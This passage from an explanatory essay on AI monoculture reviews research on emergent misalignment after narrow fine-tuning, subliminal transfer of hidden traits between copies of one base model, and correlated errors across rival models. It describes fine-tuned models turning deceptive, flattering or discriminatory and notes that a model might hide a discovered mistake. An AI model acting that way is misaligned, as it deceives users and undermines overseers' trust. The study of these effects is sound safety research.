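As a control, the researchers fine-tuned a model on the same kind of insecure code, but presented it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment, known as emergent misalignment, largely disappeared, so the apparent intent behind the code seemed to matter more than the code itself.

Other researchers have since produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and several other kinds of data. They have also produced it with rank-1 adapters, which would add only 16,384 numbers to the matrix of 67 million weights described above. A small adapter can therefore greatly change a model's behaviour.

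The size of the effect varies enormously between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets each and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and discrimination. They left out test questions from the same field as the training data. If r is the rate of a bad behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, their score is

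(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A model that went from 20 percent to 60 percent would score 0.5, because it moved halfway to the worst possible result.

Averaged over all datasets and behaviours, the scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Some of Ministral's score may come from a loss of ability, since it also got worse at ordinary tests. Qwen's score may be near zero because the adapters didn't touch part of its unusual architecture. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so another run might give somewhat different scores.

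The original result doesn't always replicate, either. When Domingues and colleagues trained their models on insecure code and asked the original eight questions, the average rate of misaligned answers rounded to zero, although their own tests detected a shift towards discrimination. Nadaf fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on both versions of the code, and the version with the innocent explanation led to slightly more misaligned answers (4.5 to 8 percent, against 1.8 to 5.2 percent for the other).

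Still, the evidence as a whole goes against the idea that specialising only locates a task. Two copies of one base model can end up with quite different conduct on questions that neither copy's fine-tuning covered. They can also go wrong in different ways. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with the same rate of misaligned answers on the original questions, Domingues and colleagues found that 68 percent differed by more than 0.2 on at least one of the eight behaviours. (Some of these pairs had different bases.)

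Nadaf looked inside the Qwen model, before any harmful fine-tuning, for the source of the misaligned answers that such fine-tuning produces. Nadaf had the model read the same answer twice, once with instructions describing the speaker as reckless and once as careful, and recorded how its internal activity differed. The differences for medicine, finance, sport and code lay largely along the same few directions. When Nadaf fine-tuned the model on bad advice while blocking its activity in those directions, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero. Blocking random directions made no difference. Adding activity along the same directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time.

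The fine-tuning apparently located a character rather than a task. If that is correct, the base model largely determines which characters are available, and fine-tuning affects which one appears. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, where a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning helped to predict its alignment scores afterwards. Nadaf's result comes from a single model, and blocking those directions also prevented the model from learning the narrow task, so it did not cleanly separate the character from the task.

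In all these experiments, the researchers chose training data to cause trouble. More often, a hospital or bank fine-tunes a model on reasonable examples of its own work. For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained models on the same prompts with good answers, and those models' scores stayed near zero. Most specialised copies will therefore probably keep roughly the values of the model they came from. The exceptions will come from flawed data, and their owners may not notice, because the copy can still do its job well.

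### Traits that pass between copies

Copies that have diverged can become more alike again if one produces training data for another. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found an odd form of this, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a teacher model that it loved cats and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They kept only replies made up entirely of numbers and separators, and fine-tuned a student model on 10,000 of them. The student was never given the instruction about cats, but when asked for its favourite animal, it named cats more often than before.

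Cloud and colleagues' explanation relies on the teacher and student having the same starting weights. If the teacher is a slightly changed version of the student, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs tends to move its weights in the same direction as the teacher's moved. A student trained on the teacher's numbers can therefore also pick up its love of cats. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from unrelated weights.

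Nief and colleagues later found that the effect depended on the adapter's rank and on the surrounding text. A preference for cats passed on best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, and the effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. In one test, a student model named wolves 50 percent of the time when its evaluation began with the same standard instructions as its training and 13 percent of the time without them, compared with 9 percent before training. The researchers concluded that this is an unreliable way for traits to spread.

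Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, disagree with Nief and colleagues on two points. They found transfer with full fine-tuning, and between models with different starting weights, training data and architectures. But a shared origin made a big difference when students learned from the teacher's numbers. In their Pythia models, 97 percent of students with the same base as the teacher developed a stronger preference than any control student, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When starting weights and data order both differed, 19 percent did, with a median increase of 0.8 points. The advantage wasn't consistent when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, as they do in some kinds of distillation. Most of the detailed tests used very small models, which may explain part of the disagreement.

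Two other studies found no transfer between models with different bases. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), preferences for cats, dogs and tigers didn't pass between an OLMo model and a Qwen model in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a skill instead of a preference. The teacher had learned to count letters in words with 97.6 percent accuracy, and the students trained only on its answers to unrelated instructions. A student with the same base as the teacher gained 16.8 percentage points at letter counting, and 32.5 in a modified version of the experiment, while a student with a different base gained nothing.

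Suppose a company fine-tunes one base model into a coding version and a tutoring version, and uses the first to write exercises for the second. A fault in the coding version could reach the tutoring version through exercises that seem harmless and pass every filter. The experiments suggest that this risk is greater between two versions of one base than between unrelated models, though they don't show that it happens often in commercial training. The greater risk is a reason to count the two versions as less than two independent systems.

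### Copies that keep learning on the job

So far the copies have learned from a fixed dataset and then gone to work. An AI worker that kept learning from experience, as people do, might be much more useful. If a million instances each changed their own weights as they worked, they would gradually become a million different models. The alternative is to collect what they learn and use it to train one model that they all share.

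Developers have a strong economic reason to collect what instances learn and train on it centrally. Training a model with N parameters takes about 6N operations per token, however many instances use the result. If a million instances each had to learn the same lesson separately, the training would take a million times as much computation. Running the model takes 2N operations per token, so if developers trained on 1 percent of the tokens that the instances processed, training would add only 3 percent to the computation used to run them.

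Advocates of merging point out that developers already do something like this when they train a large model. Thousands of chips hold copies of the model, each copy works out a change to the weights from its own batch of data, and the system combines the changes. Training still works when some copies are slightly out of date. Working instances could learn in the same way. When an instance encountered a new or difficult case, it would send a few kilobytes of text to a central cluster, which would keep training on these cases and send back small updates so that no instance was more than a few hours behind.

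Most of an instance's work produces nothing worth sending to the others. An instance that searches part of a list of possible solutions and finds none that work can report that in a sentence, which the others can read without any change to their weights. One general update an hour might be enough.

Separately fine-tuned copies of a model often can't be merged without losing some of what each learned. Training a model on one task tends to make it slightly worse at others, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting when it is severe. The loss may be tolerable for a few tasks, but it is much harder to believe that someone could fine-tune a million copies separately, merge them into one model of the same size, and keep everything each had learned.

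A little mathematics shows why both sides can be right. Let u and v be the changes that two copies make to the same starting weights, and let L be the model's error on some task. If the changes didn't interfere, their effects on L would simply add up. The amount by which the combined effect differs from that sum is roughly

uᵀHv

where H describes how the slope of L changes from place to place. In ordinary training u and v are tiny, and the product of two tiny changes is negligible. The copies then start again from the same combined weights. If they train separately until each change is ten times as large, the interference is a hundred times as large. So it should be easy to merge often and hard to merge after a long separation.

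A merged adapter is easy to store, because adding two adapters of rank 16 gives one of rank 32 at most, which is still small. But adding up the changes doesn't give the same model as training on all the data together. Nadaf found that a model trained on bad advice from four fields at once became more broadly misaligned than one would expect from adding up separately trained changes.

Merging can work reasonably well, and hobbyists often use ready-made tools to combine fine-tuned models. A developer can also avoid merging weights by distilling both specialists into a new model. But the collected text is easier to work with than the separately changed weights, because the central cluster can train on text from all the copies in one run. That favours a single, constantly updated model, or perhaps one for each broad field, over a million diverging ones.

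The owners of the instances may not agree to pool what their copies learn. A hospital can't send its patients' records to a shared training cluster, and a trading firm that finds a profitable method won't want its rivals' copies to learn it. Such customers would keep their lessons in private memories or adapters, which would also protect them from flaws in other customers' lessons. If a few thousand examples of bad work can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects, a careless hourly update could do the same to every instance at once.

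Each private adapter is fitted to a particular set of base weights, so when the developer changes the base, the customer has to test the adapter again and probably retrain it. The adapter usually won't work at all on a completely new base model. Muse Wonder came about six months after Meta's first Muse model, so an adapter made for the first might have had only that long to drift. Memories kept as text can last much longer because the next model can read them.

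## Whether separately trained models think alike

Models from different developers share no weights, so they might make mistakes independently. The effective number used so far assumes that they do, because it depends only on each model's share of use.

### Why rival models might turn out similar

The most obvious reason separately trained models think alike is that developers all train them on large parts of the public internet. A false claim that appears on thousands of pages will probably reach every model.

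Similar methods are another reason separately trained models might think alike. Nearly all leading language models are Transformers and go through similar post-training. Size may add to the similarity. Yang and colleagues found in 2020 that once neural networks are large enough, their predictions vary less from one training run to the next. If this holds for today's language models, two very large models trained on similar data would be more alike than two small ones. However, those experiments repeated the same training recipe, and rival companies' recipes differ at least somewhat.

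Distillation passes on mistakes more directly. The hidden traits from the previous section seem to pass mainly between models with a common base, but any student model can learn a false statement written in plain words. A developer may even distill another model unintentionally, because the web now contains a lot of AI-written text.

Developers also test their models on the same public benchmarks and keep the changes that raise the scores. A weakness that no benchmark covers can therefore remain in every company's models.

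Human feedback can make models more alike than the people who gave it. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer a confident answer and 40 percent prefer a cautious one. A developer who trains for the highest average rating may get a model that is nearly always confident, and ten developers who do this may get ten such models.

Outsiders can't easily tell which cause matters most, because companies keep their training data and methods secret.

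### An effective number for correlated errors

Suppose n models estimate the same quantity. Their errors all have variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation r. If we average the n estimates, the variance of the error is

(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

With independent errors, r is zero and the variance is σ²/n. The correlated models are therefore worth as much as this number of independent ones:

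effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For ten models with r = 0.5, the effective number is 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8. Adding more models barely raises it, because it can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 in this case.

The formula assumes that all the models are equally accurate, every pair is equally correlated, and we take a simple average of their answers. It also leaves out any constant error that the models share. If ten models all overestimate every price by $20 and their remaining errors are independent, the formula gives ten, but averaging does not remove the $20 error.

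A test of whether models think alike must measure the correlation between their errors rather than their answers. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) had five models vote on whether software packages were relevant to cryptography, and estimated that the five were worth 1.6 independent evaluations. It compared how much the number of yes votes varied across packages with how much it would vary if five independent voters had the same chance of saying yes to every package. But this method would count five perfect models as one, because they would always vote together. Some of the agreement among the five models was presumably due to their being right.

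*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how often nine models from seven families, mostly from 2024 and 2025, make the same errors. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and the majority label counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such pair would be expected.

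Across three datasets of this kind, the nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5 votes, while panels of ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8. The people had an advantage because their own majority defined the right answer.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore looks only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and measures how often they chose the same wrong answer.

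One dataset covered 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford. When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so they would agree a third of the time if they chose among those at random. A second dataset covered 349 models, mostly open-weight, and 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard. Most of these questions had ten options. When both models were wrong, the average pair agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

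For the third dataset, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated a quarter of the combinations by hand. A model's error was its rating minus the human one. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65, which would make ten models equivalent to 1.5 independent ones. This may overstate the correlation, because any oddity in the human ratings affects every model's error.

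Kim and colleagues then checked what predicted agreement on wrong answers. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average models, compared with 5 points on Hugging Face.

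Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 stood out by giving the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the models were related.

### How much agreement is too much?

Two models can make the same mistakes more often than random choice would predict because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and some questions are harder. Difficulty alone can make errors correlate. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard. Two models each get 5 percent of the easy questions and 55 percent of the hard ones wrong, and their mistakes are independent within each half. Each model is wrong on 30 percent of the test. If all the questions were equally difficult, both models would be wrong on 9 percent of them. Instead, both are wrong on about 15 percent, and the correlation between their errors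 is 0.30.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the two leaderboards with a baseline that allows for difficulty. They borrowed a method from educational testing, in which the probability that model j gets item i right is

Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the item is, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. Φ converts the result into a probability. Any correlation that remains after subtracting these predictions counts as excess agreement. When Jo and colleagues let d vary between items, the excess shrank greatly, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

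This doesn't prove that the models are independent. The method treats each answer option as a separate item, so it counts a wrong option that almost every model picks as a hard item. It can therefore attribute the pattern that Kim and colleagues found to item difficulty rather than to similarity between the models.

The method also estimates each question's difficulty from the models' own answers, so the result depends on which models are included. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed almost unrelated, because any question they all missed looked hard. Their similarity appeared only when the researchers added other companies' models. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. They concluded that the Hugging Face models, which clustered by family and contributor, had some real similarity, but that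 the Helm data were inconclusive.

To measure difficulty without using the models, Kohli grouped questions by how much people disagreed about them. On the main dataset, difficulty measured this way explained only 7 to 14 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy that nine independent voters would have had. This measure may miss some of the difficulty for models, because a question can be easy for people and hard for models.

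The right baseline for comparing models' errors depends on the purpose. A researcher testing whether shared methods have made models alike should adjust for the difficulty of each case, because even models that work differently may all miss a hard one. But a bank estimating how often ten models will miss the same fraud should not make that adjustment, because it loses money whatever the reason they missed it.

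### Tests on models from 2026

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested up to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models have since overtaken all three. The correlation between errors varied a lot with the task. The last column below gives the effective number, calculated with the formula.

| Task | Models | Average correlation | Worth of ten models |
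|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 67 | 0.53 | 1.7 |
| Mix of easier tests | 15 | 0.46 | 1.9 |
| Harder multiple-choice questions, many subjects | 15 | 0.38 | 2.3 |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 0.27 | 2.9 |
| Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 52 | 0.25 | 3.1 |

Asking different models is still better than asking one model repeatedly. In one of Chen's tests, errors had a correlation of 0.80 across repeated answers from the best model and 0.42 across six different models of similar accuracy. At those correlations, ten answers from the best model would be worth 1.2 independent answers, and ten from different models would be worth 2.1. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation* (2026) reports a similar gap for 15 small models making rough numerical estimates. The correlation was 0.91 within one model and 0.59 between different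 models, so 30 answers from different models were worth about 1.65 independent answers.

Models from different families are only somewhat less correlated than models from the same family. In Chen's tests, the correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.46 between families on the easier mix, and 0.40 and 0.38 on the harder questions. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found a bigger difference among 15 open-weight models judging whether statements were true. They inferred each model's verdict from its internal activity. The correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 between them, but the share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower between families, at 8.9 percent compared with 9.8 percent within them. With another way of reading the internal activity, the share was higher between families, at 8.9 percent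 compared with 8.4 percent.

The arithmetic explains why the gain is so small. If each model wrongly accepts a share p of false statements, both accept

p² + r × p(1 − p)

If two models are each wrong 20 percent of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong 9.8 percent of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that to 8.2 percent, while lowering each model's error rate to 15 percent, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces it to 6.8 percent. A more accurate model from the same family can therefore be a better choice than a less accurate one from another family.

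Pairwise correlations also don't determine how often a whole group fails together. If three models are each wrong half the time and no two models' errors are correlated, all three could be wrong together on a quarter of the questions or on none. Chen found that all 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that they would all fail the same 2.1 percent.

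The format of the questions also affected the results. Chen gave models 79 science questions with multiple-choice options, and at least one model got each question right. Without the options, there were ten that no model got right. With dozens of models, a few will often guess correctly from a short list, so multiple-choice tests can make a group look more varied than it would be in ordinary work.

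### Forecasts and human forecasters

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, with yes as 1 and no as 0. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it hardly changed when Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. By the formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

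Much of the correlation could arise even if the models were nothing alike, because their errors are measured against the same outcomes. If two people picked probabilities at random between 0.15 and 0.85, and half the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of 0.86. Spiro compares the models' 0.77 with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but the human range comes from earlier research and may not be comparable. All three models also overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is stronger evidence that they are alike.

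Spiro also tested whether the models' errors had spread to people. On 179 questions open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the Metaculus crowd moved towards the forecasts that the models later gave, but it also moved towards the truth. After adjusting for that, a 10-point gap between the models and the crowd was associated with a shift of only about 0.2 points towards the models, which could easily be chance. The test had just a 23 percent probability of detecting an effect of that size, so it can't rule one out. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, and probably less likely than most people to copy a chatbot.

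The models may instead have learned their biases from human writing. Across five topics, the crowd's biases before ChatGPT had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' biases. However, five topics are very few, and the correlation disappeared in later questions.

### Answers with no right answer

Different models can also give similar answers to requests that have no single correct answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests based on real users' messages, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They used another model to convert each answer into a list of numbers, then compared the lists to get a similarity score, which is close to 1 when two answers have similar meanings. For 79 percent of requests, a single model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different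 models' answers was 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

Jiang and colleagues note that answers to unrelated requests score only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two sensible answers to the same request will score higher than that. In their comparison, pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so the criticism does not explain all of the similarity they found.

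Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5 percent of the answers used a river. They dispute the original claim that answers fall into two clusters, river and weaver, because the other answers were spread over many ideas. But the answers were still very concentrated on one idea.

People might do the same, since the river is an ancient metaphor for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that most of their online participants had used AI. Wenger and Kenett (2025), whom Kim and colleagues cite, compared models with people on creative tasks and found that the models' answers were much more alike than the people's.

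Some of the similarity between models is only a default that prompting can change. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent, but the number of different ideas didn't clearly rise.

### Whether better models are more alike

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend using a similarity measure that adjusts for chance agreement. In Kohli's panel, keeping only the best model from each family raised the average correlation from 0.39 to about 0.44.

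Part of this trend may come from errors in the tests' answer keys. If 2 percent of a test's answer key is wrong, a model that answers those questions correctly will be marked wrong on them. Those questions would make up 5 percent of the apparent mistakes of a model that scores 60 percent, but 40 percent for a model that scores 95 percent. Two excellent models would then seem to share many errors on questions they had both answered correctly.

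*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) contains a possible counterexample. On 62 tasks, the deviations of the two best models, Claude and Gemini, were almost uncorrelated (0.12), while those of eight weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90. But Claude and Gemini are only one pair, and with so few tasks their true correlation could plausibly be as high as 0.36.

Separately trained models probably become more alike on multiple-choice tests as they become more capable, but it is much less clear that they do on difficult open-ended work. Even where they do, shared failures can become rarer. Two models that are each wrong 30 percent of the time, with a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, fail together on about 15 percent of questions. If their error rate falls to 10 percent and the correlation doubles to 0.6, they fail together on about 6 percent.

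### Errors and values

There is less evidence that models have similar values, and making similar errors doesn't imply that they do. Two models might both misjudge a drug's side effects, but on discovering the mistake, one might admit it and the other hide it. Models that get quite different questions wrong might also share a tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

Kohli's nine models also took a test in which they chose the better of two answers. Their errors had a correlation of 0.44, so the nine models together were worth two independent votes. This test comes a little closer to measuring values, but it had fixed right answers, so it mostly measured whether the models could recognise a good one.

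Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of several hundred answers, then compared the average ratings with scores from language models and from reward models, which developers use to score answers during training. The models' scores matched the average ratings less closely where the raters disagreed. If several developers relied on similar reward models, their products could favour the same answers to questions on which people are divided.

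Separately trained models may differ more in their values than in their factual errors, because developers can't easily choose which false beliefs a model picks up from the web, but they do choose what to reward in post-training. A company that wants its model to refuse dangerous requests and a government that wants obedience would reward different behaviour, even if their models shared most of their training data. But most commercial developers want a helpful assistant that customers like, and they may all accidentally reward flattery.

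Measuring this likeness would run into the baseline problem again. If two models both refuse to help plan a murder, they agree because both developers wanted them to refuse, much as two accurate models agree because both are right. The tests proposed earlier, in which different goals lead to different actions, would therefore be most informative in situations the developers hadn't anticipated.

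## What shared errors cost and what variety gains

Models from rival companies share many of their mistakes, and copies of one model share nearly all of them. Shared mistakes can make many decisions fail at once, and can lead every employer or lender to refuse the same person. If the models also approach problems in similar ways, people and AI systems may try a narrower range of ideas. These risks should be considered separately, because evidence about one is often of little use in judging the others.

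### When many decisions fail at once

Suppose a thousand banks each use a model that has a 1 percent chance of failing badly in any given year. If the models fail independently, about ten banks are in trouble each year. If all the banks use one model, which fails everywhere or nowhere, the long-run average is still ten a year, but no banks are in trouble in about 99 years out of 100, and all thousand are in trouble in the other.

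If damage adds up in proportion to the number of failures, it doesn't matter whether they happen together, and a shared model with a 0.9 percent chance of failure is better than a thousand separate ones at 1 percent. But healthy banks can take over the customers of ten failed banks, and nobody can do that for a thousand. If damage grows with the square of the number of failures, and every model has a 1 percent chance of failing each year, the expected damage is about 110 units a year with independent models and 10,000 with a shared one. To match the independent models, the shared model would need a failure rate of about 0.011 percent, some ninety times lower. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) gives recent disruptions involving Amazon Web Services and the security company CrowdStrike as examples of what happens when many organisations depend on the same component.

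Averaging several models' answers changes the comparison. But if the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging any number of them cuts error variance by at most half, which is what averaging two independent models would achieve, as the previous section showed. A single model with less than half the error variance of the others therefore beats the average of any number of them.

### Two employers and one ranking

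Sharing a model can do harm even when nothing unusual happens. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) imagined two employers who each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate is worth the same to both employers, but neither employer knows that value. An employer can use its own ranking, whose errors are independent of its rival's, or an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for everyone who uses it. The employers hire in random order. Each picks the highest candidate still available on its ranking, and candidates accept any offer.

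Suppose there are three candidates, A, B and C, worth 2, 1 and 0. In one standard model of ranking errors, the Mallows model, the probability of a ranking is proportional to

φ⁻ᵈ

where d is the number of pairs in the wrong order and φ measures accuracy. If φ is 2 for the private rankings, the correct order ABC has a weight of 1. ACB and BAC have one pair wrong and a weight of 1/2, BCA and CAB have a weight of 1/4, and CBA has a weight of 1/8. Dividing by the total, 2.625, shows that a private ranking puts A at the top 57.1 percent of the time, B 28.6 percent and C 14.3 percent.

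The employer that hires first then gets a candidate worth 1.43 on average. The second employer uses an independent ranking to choose between the remaining two and gets a candidate worth 1.05 on average. Each employer is equally likely to go first, so each can expect 1.241.

Now let the shared ranking have a φ of 2.17, so that it puts A at the top 59.8 percent of the time. An employer's average result is:

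| | Rival uses its private ranking | Rival uses the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Employer uses its private ranking | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Employer uses the shared ranking | 1.276 | 1.235 |

Each employer gets more from the shared ranking whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then ends up with 1.235 instead of 1.241.

The reason is that employers who share a ranking don't get a second, independent look at the candidates. Suppose the first employer hires B by mistake. A second employer with its own ranking would choose A over C 76 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent if it used the shared ranking that wrongly put B first.

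The loss in this example is only half a percent, and it occurs in a narrow range. If the shared ranking puts A at the top less than about 59.3 percent of the time, one of the employers does better by keeping its private ranking. Above about 60.5 percent, both gain from sharing. In this example, a shared model therefore only has to be moderately better than the two private ones to give better results.

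Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that under the Mallows model, whatever the candidates are worth, there is some accuracy at which sharing backfires like this. They also give an example, with a different kind of error, in which the loss is about 4 percent. But under some models of error sharing makes no difference, and in one case with 15 candidates an employer does better with its rival's ranking than with an independent one of equal accuracy.

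Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that when employers choose their rankings freely and none wants to switch, the people they hire are worth, in total, at least half as much as under the best possible choice of rankings. This holds for any number of employers and rankings. The argument looks at the candidates who would have been hired under that best choice. If earlier employers have already taken at least half of those candidates' value, the total is at least half the best possible. If not, more than half of that value is still available, and employers could get it by switching rankings, so the total must be at least half the best possible when no employer wants to switch.

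The proof assumes that no hire has negative value and that every ranking is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. A model with a systematic bias can violate the second assumption, and then the loss can be much larger.

### The same person refused everywhere

The employers' total doesn't show what happens to a particular applicant. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring repeated refusal by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 10 percent of good applicants. If their errors were independent, 0.1 percent of good applicants would be refused by all three. If 1 percent are in fact refused by all three, the measure is ten.

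The researchers trained small models to predict different things about the same people, using German credit records and US census data. Models trained on the same people's records generally failed the same individuals more often than models trained on separate samples, although error rates were almost the same in both groups. Sharing a base model had less consistent effects. In a test with photographs of celebrities, models built on a shared base repeated each other's failures less than models trained from scratch. The researchers suggest that the base model's much broader training kept the models built on it from learning the quirks of one dataset.

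*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) later examined 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers. All of the employers screened applicants with models from one company, pymetrics, which scores people on how they play online games. On average, the models gave 42 percent of applications a negative recommendation. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent got a negative recommendation every time. If each recommendation were independent, with a 42 percent chance of being negative, the figure would be about 0.02 percent.

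That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of sharing. Even independent judges would agree about some weak candidates, and people who apply ten times may be those who keep failing to get jobs. Many of the positions also used different models. But pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so one unusually poor performance could count against someone at many employers. Using different models doesn't help much if they all rely on the same unrepresentative evidence.

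The researchers also ran every applicant through every model. Each applicant would have been recommended by at least one model, but many had not applied to the right position. Applicants would have to apply to 25 positions to bring the share rejected everywhere below 0.1 percent, compared with ten if the models' decisions were independent.

### How much of the case against monoculture survives

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that monoculture is less harmful than critics think. It considers objections about exclusion, people's control over their own prospects, and information. Raghavan also co-authored the two-employer model.

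On exclusion, they reply that the number of jobs doesn't depend on how employers rank people. If 100 candidates apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without, whether or not employers share a ranking. Even with a shared ranking, someone whom one employer rejects may be the next employer's first choice among those left. Separate rankings can also be harsh, because a candidate whom every employer ranks second may get no job if each employer has a different favourite.

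A shared algorithm might still exclude different people than separate ones would, perhaps all from one ethnic group. Hedden and Raghavan say this depends on the algorithms. If every available algorithm is extremely biased against some group, separate ones are safer, because they may be biased against different groups. If none is that biased, a shared ranking can't put a whole group at the bottom, but a mixture of rankings could still leave all its members without jobs. They add that discrimination may be easier to find in one algorithm than in many. The pymetrics data support this point. By examining one company's models, researchers found that Black applicants were rejected at rates that could prompt scrutiny under US guidelines for about a tenth of the positions with enough data.

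The reply works for jobs, at least for the number of people who go without one, though somebody who needs 25 applications instead of ten is still worse off. It fails where nothing limits the number of refusals. If every bank uses the same fraud detector, a customer it wrongly flags may be unable to open an account anywhere, and nobody else gains an account as a result. Hedden and Raghavan accept that exclusion could be worse without a fixed number of places, and leave medicine and criminal justice to later work.

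The objection about control takes two opposite forms. A single algorithm might leave people no way to improve their prospects, or it might make cheating too rewarding, because a trick that fools it would work everywhere it is used. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a good shared algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent work, and that separate algorithms favour people who have the means to send many applications. Separate algorithms also allow cheating, since a candidate can study one employer's system and target only that one. These considerations support both sides, and I don't expect them to settle the matter in general.

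The objection about information is partly right, because several independent judges together know more than one judge of the same quality. Hedden and Raghavan simulated hiring from 1,000 candidates and found that employers with separate estimates hired better people than employers who shared one equally accurate estimate. But employers who shared the average of all the separate estimates did best.

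Suppose people choose between two products, and each person picks the one with the better record so far. If the better product has bad luck early on, everyone may abandon it, and then no new evidence can correct the mistake. Separate groups that don't share records each have a chance of discovering the better product. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, separate groups are more likely to produce the evidence that identifies it. In a hiring simulation, keeping information separate also led to better hires than ordinary sharing, but a shared system that began with everyone's information pooled led to even better ones.

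Pooling is therefore their main answer, but they doubt that it is always practical, since someone has to collect all the information and build the estimates. Pooling is also a poor argument for having few models, because averaging ten models requires training all ten and running each of them on every case. If every employer used that average, the result would be a monoculture by Hedden and Raghavan's definition, even though it would still contain ten models.

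### Training models to fail separately

A developer might try to create some of this variety on purpose. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies how a developer with a single dataset could train several accurate models that rarely all fail the same person. If one training run has probability q of producing a model that is wrong about a given person, then the probability that k models, each trained on its own independent dataset, are all wrong about that person is qᵏ.

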